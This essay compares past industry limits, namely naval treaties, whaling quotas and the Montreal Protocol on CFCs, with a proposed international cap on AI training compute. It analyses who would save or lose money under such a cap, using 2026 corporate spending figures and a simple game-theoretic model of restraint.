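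Shearer went to Geneva with press credentials from the New York *Daily News*. He handed out anti-British statements every day and gave reporters tables of guns and tonnages from a navy booklet. The *New York Times* repeated his claim that Britain had exceeded its battleship tonnage, and the British government protested. In a 1929 letter reported in the newspaper article *Against Britain*, Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, complained that Shearer had deliberately misrepresented a statement that Britain accepted parity with the United States.

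But Shearer learned little of importance at Geneva. French journalists, not Shearer, revealed the large British figure for cruisers, the most damaging leak of the conference. A later State Department investigation found that he had little influence on the American delegates or their technical advisers.

The governments had enough reasons of their own to disagree. The United States told its delegates not to go above 400,000 tons of cruisers, while Britain said it needed at least 465,000 tons if the limit was to last until 1936. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, an American adviser, thought his country could safely break up the conference rather than give way, and he helped talk the chief delegate out of a compromise. In London, Winston Churchill persuaded the cabinet that a breakdown would do little harm. President Coolidge wanted a clear statement of the American position, regardless of who would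 be blamed. Shearer made the atmosphere worse, but the conference would very probably have failed even without him.

His own accounts of his influence conflict. In 1929 he sued the shipbuilders for $257,655 in unpaid fees and boasted of having spent large sums to break up the conference. A few weeks later he told senators that he did not claim to have broken it up, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. He had a motive to exaggerate in the lawsuit and to play down his part before the Senate, so neither statement is strong evidence. The same is true of a March 1929 letter in which he told the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen cruisers (United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*).

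Fanning offers a better explanation of that bill. Congress was angry about Geneva, and grew angrier in 1928 when Britain and France privately agreed on naval limits that would have covered the large cruisers the Americans wanted but not smaller ones. Lobbying by peace groups probably helped cut the navy's original request from $725 million to $224 million. The shipbuilders got cruisers to build, but fewer than the navy had asked for.

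Shearer's lawsuit hurt the firms more than he had hurt the conference. President Hoover, who was preparing for new naval talks, encouraged an inquiry and told his secretary of state that the case might make a "useful public example". The Senate gave its naval committee $10,000 to investigate, according to Time, and a subcommittee held hearings from September 1929 to January 1930. Bethlehem Steel told Hoover that, as far as its leaders could recall, they had not heard of Shearer until December 1927 (the American Presidency Project reprints the letter). The affair turned newspapers and Congress against the builders just before the London conference, which did limit cruisers.

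A second Senate inquiry, under Gerald Nye of North Dakota, began in 1934 and examined the profits, bidding and lobbying of arms makers in general. It did not find that they had started wars by themselves, though most of its members wanted the government to take over the industry. Congress had already limited profits on naval contracts to 10 per cent in March 1934, in a law that also authorised 102 more ships.

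### Whaling quotas

Whaling companies had far more influence over their limit. Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, and most of the important ones had whaling fleets. The convention's purpose was to conserve whales and so allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry". A commission of the member governments set the catch limits.

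For the Antarctic, the commission set a single annual limit in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, each of which yielded roughly the same amount of oil. Companies had used the unit in the early 1930s, when a glut had ruined the price of whale oil and they agreed among themselves to produce less. The unit suited that purpose because it measured how much oil would reach the market, but it was a poor way to protect whales. Crews could fill the commission's first limit of 16,000 units with any mix of species, so they kept killing blue whales whenever they met one, however few remained.

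Until 1962 the limit applied to the combined catch of all countries, and whaling stopped for the season when that catch reached it. Each company therefore tried to catch as many whales as it could before the season closed. Companies bought faster and more powerful catching boats, and the Antarctic season shrank from about four months after World War II to about two in the mid-1950s. The companies then needed large catches to pay for the boats.

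Scientists warned in the 1950s that the International Whaling Commission's catch limits were too high, but any government could exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. When Norway and the Netherlands left the commission in 1959 in a dispute over shares, the other members suspended the limit for two seasons to get them back. In 1962 the five Antarctic whaling countries agreed on national shares. Japan got 33 per cent, Norway 32, the Soviet Union 20, Britain 9 and the Netherlands 6.

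Even a company with the whales to itself might have caught too many. Suppose a stock of whales is worth *V* and grows by a fraction *r* each year. Catching only the growth brings in *rV* a year for ever, which is worth *rV*/*i* today at an interest rate of *i*. Killing all the whales now brings in *V*. If *r* is 4 per cent and *i* is 10 per cent, catching only the growth is worth 0.4*V*, so a company that cares only about money makes more by killing them all and investing the proceeds. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark made this argument in 1973. The argument overstates the danger a little, since the last whales are expensive to find and companies usually give up before then. But it explains why appeals to the industry's long-term interest had so little effect.

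By the early 1960s the limit no longer restricted the catch, because the fleets could not find enough whales to reach it. In the 1962–63 season the commission allowed 15,000 units and the fleets caught about 11,300. The next season it allowed 10,000 and they caught about 8,400. It did not cut the limit to 4,500 until 1965, and by then Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling. Norway, where the modern industry began, followed within a few years. Margarine makers could use cheap vegetable and fish oils, so scarcity did not raise the price of whale oil enough to save the companies.

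The companies that left could sell their fleets along with their share of the limit. Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets mainly for their quotas, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham in *Too Much Is Never Enough*. The sales paid the owners to leave but did not reduce the total catch, because the buyer used the quotas.

Some of the worst abuse in whaling came from the Soviet Union, which had no private companies. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports. In the Antarctic they reported 2,710 humpbacks and killed more than 48,000. State planners set high production targets without asking whether enough whales remained, which gave managers much the same reason to cheat as companies seeking a profit. The Soviet Union resisted international observers for years before accepting them in 1972.

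In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. Proposals for a halt failed in the International Whaling Commission that year and in the next two because they fell short of the required three-quarters of the votes. From 1979 many countries with no whaling industry joined the commission, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. In 1979 the commission banned factory ships from hunting any species except the small minke whale. In July 1982 it voted to set catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The measure needed 24 votes and passed 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions.

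Few of the 25 governments that voted for the ban had anything to lose. Seychelles proposed it, and the United States, which had pressed for a halt for years, had closed its last whaling station about ten years earlier. The campaign against whaling won the votes, but the industry had already collapsed in most of the countries that might have blocked the ban. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), another campaign group, puts the fall in blue whale numbers at up to 90 per cent, so for the largest species, scarcity had already ended most of the hunting.

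The ban did restrict the countries that were still whaling, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections to it. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, which were worth more to it than whaling. The Soviet Union stopped whaling in 1987, when its one remaining fleet had become too expensive to run. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019. The ban has lasted more than forty years, but the countries that still wanted to hunt have mostly found ways to avoid it.

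### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases and liquids that do not burn. From the 1930s manufacturers put them in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the ground from most ultraviolet light.

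The producers at first called this an unproven theory. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop if reputable evidence showed harm, but it opposed regulation in the meantime. It also began to look for substitutes. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont cut back its research around 1980, when further rules came to seem unlikely. It knew of chemicals that might work, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay for them while CFCs remained legal.

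By 1986 the American CFC industry had changed its position. British scientists had found a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. American producers expected new rules at home and feared that European rivals would escape them. In September 1986 their lobby group said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. So DuPont supported a limit before it had substitutes to sell, though it had a good idea of what they would be.

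Some historians think DuPont saw a chance to replace CFCs, an old, low-profit product, with new products that few rivals could make. Others think it mainly feared lawsuits and a harsher American law. The two motives are compatible, and the evidence fits both. CFCs brought in about $600 million of DuPont's roughly $30 billion in annual sales, so the company could afford to lose them.

European producers were less willing. The European Community had proposed to cap production capacity, which was far above what its factories were making, so the cap would have let them expand while the Americans cut back. The treaty that 24 countries and the Community signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987 limited actual production and consumption instead. Richer countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut them to 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below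 it from 1998. Poorer countries could wait ten years.

In March 1988, ten days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. World output fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to close to zero by 2010, apart from small amounts for exempted uses such as asthma inhalers.

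### Why the ozone limit lasted

A large, rich country would have wanted to cut its own CFCs even if no other country had. American officials estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $20 billion to $30 billion up to 2075 and prevent harm worth trillions, most of it from skin cancer. Governments therefore had much less reason to cheat than in the two-state model, where each side would prefer to cheat if it could get away with it.

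Substitutes also let the producers accept the limit, because they could sell the new refrigerants to the same customers, often for more money. Meanwhile, the American government gave each existing producer a CFC quota based on its 1986 output, and prices rose as supply fell. Officials expected the higher prices to bring the producers billions of dollars, and Congress taxed CFCs from 1990 partly to take some of this back. A limit that divides a shrinking market among existing firms can compensate them for their losses at no cost to the government.

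The same treaty also limited methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil, and the result suggests how much substitutes mattered. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said the alternatives were worse, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for about another decade. The rules were the same, but users of methyl bromide had fewer good substitutes, and the exemptions lasted longer.

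Poorer countries needed help paying to replace CFCs. China and India used few CFCs but planned for many more refrigerators, and they refused to join until someone paid for the more expensive technology. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of changing over. It had $160 million for the first three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. By the early 2020s it had approved about $4 billion. Some of the money went directly to producers. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages.

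The parties also penalized countries that stayed out by agreeing not to buy CFCs, and later products containing CFCs, from them. The protocol has no expiry date, so producers never had a renewal to lobby against. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties from the Washington limits to the Paris climate agreement and finds none that sets out the conditions under which it would end. The Montreal parties can tighten their cuts by a vote that binds all of them, which let them bring the deadlines forward as substitutes improved.

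Some manufacturers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers were using the chemical because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. After inspections and closures, emissions fell again within about two years. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs in the air far from any factory, so the parties did not have to rely on each other's reports, whereas the whaling commission had relied on Soviet ones.

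### Profit, substitutes and compensation

The warship builders had the least power of the three industries because their own government was the customer. When it stopped buying, they could ask for subsidies or hire a lobbyist like William Shearer, but they could not keep building battleships. Whalers and CFC makers sold to other customers, so limiting them meant stopping a trade that cost the government nothing. Whaling governments mostly chose to protect the trade. The American government was more willing to act against CFCs, partly because the manufacturers could keep making money without them.

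Whether a substitute persuades an industry to accept limits depends on whether the firms losing the old business are in a position to sell the substitute. DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs itself. Vegetable oil was a good replacement for whale oil, but whaling companies did not sell it. It lowered the price of whale oil and left the companies with ships that had little other use.

Compensation can also work against a limit. Britain paid its armour makers to keep plants and men ready for when battleship building resumed. This was a reasonable precaution for a government that might have to fight, and Britain still had to order some armour from Czechoslovakia when it rearmed in the late 1930s. But the payments also made the treaty easier to end, because they preserved an industry that stood to gain from its ending. In the ozone case, the Multilateral Fund paid factories to convert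 or close, which made it more expensive to go back to CFCs and so made the limit harder to end. The sums were modest in both cases.

None of the limits that worked stopped an industry in the middle of a boom. Warship orders had already fallen after the war, and CFCs were a small part of a large company's sales. Whaling came closest to a boom in the late 1940s, when companies and governments were investing in new fleets, and governments set the catch limit too high.

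## Whether a limit on AI training compute would save anyone money

Unlike most of the shipbuilders, whalers and CFC makers, AI companies would face a limit on training compute, the total arithmetic used to build an AI model, while their sales were still multiplying. The wish to save money could support such a limit only if the limit saved money for someone with a say in the decision, which depends on what spending it would stop.

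### A ceiling of 10^24 operations

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They fear human extinction, and want to stop everyone from building AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks until someone finds a safe way to do it. They list costs to industry and financial markets among the treaty's drawbacks.

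The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need on-site approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could keep using the models they already have and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. They would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, in a declared facility open to inspectors.

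This ceiling is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. By the draft's figures, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform the permitted 10^24 operations in two years. The largest lawful training run would therefore cost less than a million dollars in chips and electricity, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

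Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The number of operations used in training is easier to define and measure, and large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also prefer to count compute, because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of.

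A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that once took about 27 times as much compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods.

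The draft cites the Washington treaty as a precedent for exchanging inventories and for setting a ceiling below what the parties already have, and a footnote names the treaty's table of ships to scrap. The draft's closest equivalent to that table is a register of chip clusters, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, which each party would update every 90 days. But owners could keep the chips listed in the register and use them to run existing models, while the ships in the Washington table were to be destroyed. Britain, Japan and the United States saved money because they stopped paying for hulls, whereas the draft would let companies go on buying chips, which are the most expensive part of AI.

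### Private, profitable and expanding

Based on the newest figures, AI spending appears to be private and growing, unlike battleship spending, but only some of the AI companies are profitable.

Amazon, Alphabet (Google), Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. They plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In January they had planned about $640 billion. The table also shows their free cash flow, the money left from operations after this spending, using Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

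| | Spent, January to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The planned totals probably include leased equipment that the nine-month figures leave out, and some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But spending is clearly rising. Bank of America forecasts that the largest cloud companies will spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

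The chip makers are now earning money from AI computing. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its sales.

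The cloud companies are profitable too, but most of them now spend more than their operations bring in. In their latest quarter, the five largest, including Oracle, spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, borrowing against income they expect later, and Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion more from investors.

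Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is somewhere in between. Its prospectus reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). About $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million, compared with $8.06 billion in all of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

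Anthropic has promised to pay about $900.9 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it for computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so the year's computing commitments alone would take all its revenue. It can meet them if its sales keep growing, or by using the $107 billion it raised in November from its stock market listing and a private share sale.

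OpenAI, its main rival, publishes less. Its revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year by October, and it expected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so the figure is uncertain. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it earned by the end of 2029. Its revenue and spending plans have both grown a great deal since then.

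### Who would save and who would lose

*AI developers* would save what they now spend on training new models. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but some of that went on answering customers' requests, and companies rarely publish the split. Developers with strong models would also gain some protection, since no newcomer could lawfully train a rival on the same scale. American CFC producers got a similar benefit from their quotas. But developers would give up most of the growth that investors are paying for. Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is to use AI to build better AI, which the draft would forbid. Anthropic would also still owe what it had promised for computing, unless its suppliers let it cancel. When Britain cancelled battleships, it settled with their makers for perhaps £1 million.

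Cloud companies have already spent the $497 billion. They could avoid some of the spending they plan for 2027, but only if a limit on training meant that they needed fewer data centres. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 per cent in a year, and customers would still want chips to run existing models. Cloud companies also own stakes in AI developers. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, worth about $306 billion at its listing price. If Anthropic cut its computing bill, its cloud suppliers would lose that revenue, but Amazon and Google would share in the saving as shareholders.

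*Chip makers* would clearly lose. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because it signed multi-year contracts for memory chips. If its customers stopped ordering, it would have to pay for parts it could not use. The only offset might be sales to China, since the draft presumes approval for chip sales between parties, while American rules now forbid Nvidia to sell its most advanced chips to Chinese companies.

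*Investors* disagree with each other. In a Bank of America survey in November, only 16 per cent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The others might welcome a reason for every company to spend less. But they also own shares in these companies, and the share prices depend on investors expecting AI to keep improving. The four largest cloud companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their latest results because investors doubted the spending would pay off, and a ban on better models would increase those doubts.

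*The American treasury* would save almost nothing, because AI companies pay for the race themselves and then pay tax. In the two-state model, its cost of racing, *c*, is therefore close to zero and may be negative, so cost would give it no reason to hold back. Even at half the federal rate of 21 per cent, the tax on Nvidia's profit in a quarter like its last would be about $8 billion. Cloud companies complicate this slightly. American law lets them deduct the full price of equipment in the year they buy it, so their tax bills would rise for a time if they stopped buying.

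The treaty could increase public spending. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government might bring scattered chips into declared facilities by using its power to take private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. They would let large data centres stay where they are under private ownership, so the cost might be modest. But owners who could no longer use their chips as planned would probably sue for the lost value.

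The Chinese treasury pays for more of its country's effort. In 2024 the state set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. However, much of the spending would probably continue under a limit on training, because China also wants its own chips for phones, cars and weapons, and because the United States restricts sales.

*Electricity users* have the best reason to expect a saving, because new data centres compete with them for power. Their discontent arguably helped the Democrats to a large victory in the congressional elections of November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Of all the groups, they most resemble the British and American taxpayers of 1921. But chips use power both to train models and to answer questions, so a limit on training would only partly reduce demand. A limit on data centres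 would serve these voters better. And where power companies have already built new plants to serve data centres, the remaining customers might have to pay for those plants.

### Do rivals spend too much because they fear each other?

The best argument that a joint limit would save money concerns companies' spending rather than governments'. A company may know it is spending more than the technology justifies but be afraid to stop because a rival that kept spending would take its customers. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors that the company's risk of investing too little was far greater than its risk of investing too much. Similarly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its research.

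Economists study such situations as contests. Suppose four companies compete for a market that will yield $1,000 billion, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total spending. Each then does best to spend $187.5 billion, the point at which another dollar spent would bring in one more dollar. Together they spend $750 billion. Each receives a quarter of the market, $250 billion, and keeps $62.5 billion after its spending. If a treaty made all four spend half as much, they would still split the market equally, and each would keep about $156 billion. No company could get this gain by cutting alone, since its share would fall to about a seventh if it halved its spending and the others did not.

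This result assumes that the size of the market does not depend on the spending. If the companies are building something that customers want more of, a cap also shrinks the market. In the example, halving the spending leaves each company worse off if the market falls below $625 billion. The argument therefore depends on how much of the spending creates new demand and how much only moves customers from one company to another.

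There is evidence that AI companies are spending both to meet new demand and to compete for existing customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, which is hard to explain by customers moving between AI companies. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But some of the spending does look defensive. Alphabet's managers have admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search results, so the company is spending heavily partly to keep people from searching elsewhere. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it may cut them further. This suggests rivalry over the same customers, although OpenAI reported that the cuts also increased use.

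Some overspending is therefore likely, but nobody knows how much, and a limit on training compute might not reduce it. After 1922 the naval powers competed in cruisers instead, and AI companies kept from training larger models could compete by building data centres, hiring salespeople and cutting prices.

### The obstacle of competition law

If the companies are overspending, an agreement among themselves to spend less would probably be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Four companies that promised each other to train smaller models would be agreeing to offer customers a worse product than competition would have given them. Their higher profits in the example would come partly at their customers' expense, which is why such agreements are legally suspect.

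A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit training compute. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the court held that competitors may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that wanted to slow down for safety would face this precedent, and companies that openly wanted to save money would have an even weaker defense.

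Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle by setting the limit in law. A company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with anyone, and American courts let competitors lobby together for a law that restricts them all. CFC producers did roughly this in 1986, when they asked for international limits. A treaty could therefore give AI companies a saving that they may not lawfully arrange for themselves. But the saving would go to the companies, so a government that agreed to a treaty for this reason would be doing them a favour without relieving its own budget. Voters who dislike the companies might object, as Congress did when officials expected CFC quotas to make the producers rich.

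### China as the follower

China trails the United States in AI, as Japan trailed it in shipbuilding in 1921. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A limit helps the country that is behind by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead.

However, the Washington ratio kept Japan behind, whereas the draft sets the same ceiling for the United States and China and gives each a veto over the body that runs the treaty. China would have the equality that Japan's admirals demanded without success until 1936, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would cede the American lead. China might also regain the right to buy American chips for approved uses, and that concession could help win its consent, as the American promise on Pacific bases helped win Japan's.

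China is also under much less financial pressure. Its public spending on AI takes a far smaller share of the budget than Japan's navy did in 1921. Chinese companies have spent far less than American ones and rely more on clever methods and on what they can learn from American models. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million, and investors' reaction to the model cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in a single day in January 2025. Because China can follow the United States so cheaply, a limit would save it little money, and its reason to sign would be to slow the Americans down.

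The United States would then give up its lead and most of the income, and the money saved would not be the government's. Congress does not fund Amazon's data centres, so senators cannot withhold the money for them as they could for Harding's warships.

### Dodge and Hochberg's objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole comparison with arms. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that is sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In their view it is a general-purpose technology, and the competition is an industrial one over chips, factories, talent and energy. (They disclose that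 Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them. The argument has to be judged on its merits either way.)

They argue that the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, and that an inspector who counted the equipment would notice no difference. They expect China would sign because it means to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to go as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud services and skilled people without asking for China's agreement.

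The point about changing uses applies less to a ceiling on training than to a rule about how people use a model. Training a large model happens before anyone uses it, and it takes many chips in one place for weeks or months. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, while groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as something that others can detect, withhold and measure, unlike data or algorithms.

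Ansari also gives the objection some support. The tools that a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip and mathematical proof of what a chip has computed, are the least developed. Meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can recognise AI training from power use and similar signs with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to disguise the training. Until better tools exist, a treaty would depend on inspectors with physical access, which again raises Coe and Vaynman's problem of what inspectors might learn.

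Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of export controls also depends on counting and tracking chips. If smugglers can evade inspectors, they can evade export controls, and Dodge and Hochberg describe several cases in which smugglers seem to have done so, including a scheme in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A treaty would admit inspectors to Chinese data centres, which export controls do not, but it would require China to cooperate.

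Treaties can limit industries too. The Montreal Protocol capped CFCs, although AI companies, unlike DuPont, have no substitute to sell that would bring in the same income. But Hughes left aircraft out of the Washington treaty for much the same reason that Dodge and Hochberg give about AI.

On money, the description of AI as industrial competition is largely right, and it is a stronger objection than the one about inspection. Governments save money by capping a weapon, but when they cap something that industry uses to earn a living, they also give up income, and better inspection would not change that.

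### If the boom ends

Investors have become nervous. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 11 per cent between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. There is little sign of a general cut so far. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

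A slump would make a limit easier to agree on. Companies that could no longer raise money for larger models would lose less by promising not to build them, and some might be glad that better-funded rivals had to stop too. Cloud companies that had borrowed heavily might want an excuse to cancel orders. In 1902, banks pushed Argentina and Chile toward an arms limit by refusing to lend to either.

A downturn would not by itself give governments a budgetary reason to limit AI training. Tax receipts would fall and ministers would look for savings, but AI training would not be in the budget for them to cut. That would change if the government had taken on the industry's debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for chips, then said that the company was not seeking this. If Washington did guarantee such loans and borrowers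 began to default, Congress would be paying for the AI race and might well want to end it.

A government in that position might also do the reverse and help the companies start building again, as Roosevelt helped the shipyards in 1933. AI spending has been adding to American economic growth, so a collapse would put people out of work.

How much a cap would then save depends on where the parties set it. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling would limit companies even in a deep slump, since almost any company could find a million dollars for a training run. But governments that wanted to save money would have no reason to set the ceiling that low, and would more likely choose a figure near what companies could still afford. Suppose the leading companies had planned runs of 10^28 FLOP and could now pay only for 10^27. A ceiling of 10^27 would save them nothing until investors returned, and by then the companies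 would want to spend again and would press their governments to raise it.

A slack ceiling could even encourage spending later, as the London treaty's unfilled cruiser allowance did for the American navy.

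## What could hold a computing limit in place if it costs its parties money

A limit on training compute would cost the United States income and some tax revenue, and it would save China little. If the two governments agreed to one anyway, they would need a reason other than saving money to stay in it. Fear of what AI might do is the obvious candidate, and companies gave it as their reason for slowing down several times in 2026. Payments, shared income and the terms of the treaty might also help.

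### Adding income and danger to the model

The two-state model assumed that weapons earn nothing and do not endanger their builder. An extension that fits AI better changes both assumptions. Building now earns an income *r* each year, so its net cost is *k* = *c* − *r*, which is negative when the income exceeds the cost. In every year that both states build, each also suffers *d*, the yearly harm that a government expects from an unrestrained race. Like the basic model, this extension is only an illustration.

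A state that cheats gains *a* − *k* in the first year. Its rival then builds too, and the cheat loses *k* + *d* in every later year. Restraint therefore holds only if

*a* ≤ *k* + δ(*k* + *d*)/(1 − δ).

Take *a* = 10 and δ = 0.8 as before, and suppose building earns 1 more than it costs, so *k* = −1. With no danger, the right-hand side is −5 and restraint fails. Neither state would even want a cap, because each earns 1 a year by racing. With a danger of 5, the right-hand side is 15 and restraint holds.

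If the danger is between 1 and 3.75, both states would prefer that neither build, but each would still gain by cheating. To remove that gain, the danger has to exceed 3.75. So in this example, the fear of harm has to be nearly four times as large as the income each state gives up, because it must also outweigh the advantage of building alone.

As before, the condition must hold for each state separately, so if one government puts the danger at 5 and the other at 3, the second will leave. Governments are likely to disagree like this because *d* is mostly a guess about rare events. A government that estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a loss worth 500 gets *d* = 5, while one that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent gets 0.5.

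The model also assumes that a state building alone runs no risk. For AI this is doubtful, since a lone developer that lost control of its systems might harm everyone. If the danger arises whenever anyone builds, a state that cheats faces it from the first year, and a danger of 3 is enough to sustain restraint. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that receives all the income. In the United States most of the income goes to companies, so the government would lose less under a cap and could accept one more easily, but the companies would lobby against it.

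### Companies that held back in 2026

Developers did hold back work or products in 2026 because they feared harm, usually for a few weeks.

| Company | What it held back | From | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February | About four months |
| OpenAI | Training of its newest models | August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | August | Several weeks |
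| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September | Until about 1 October |
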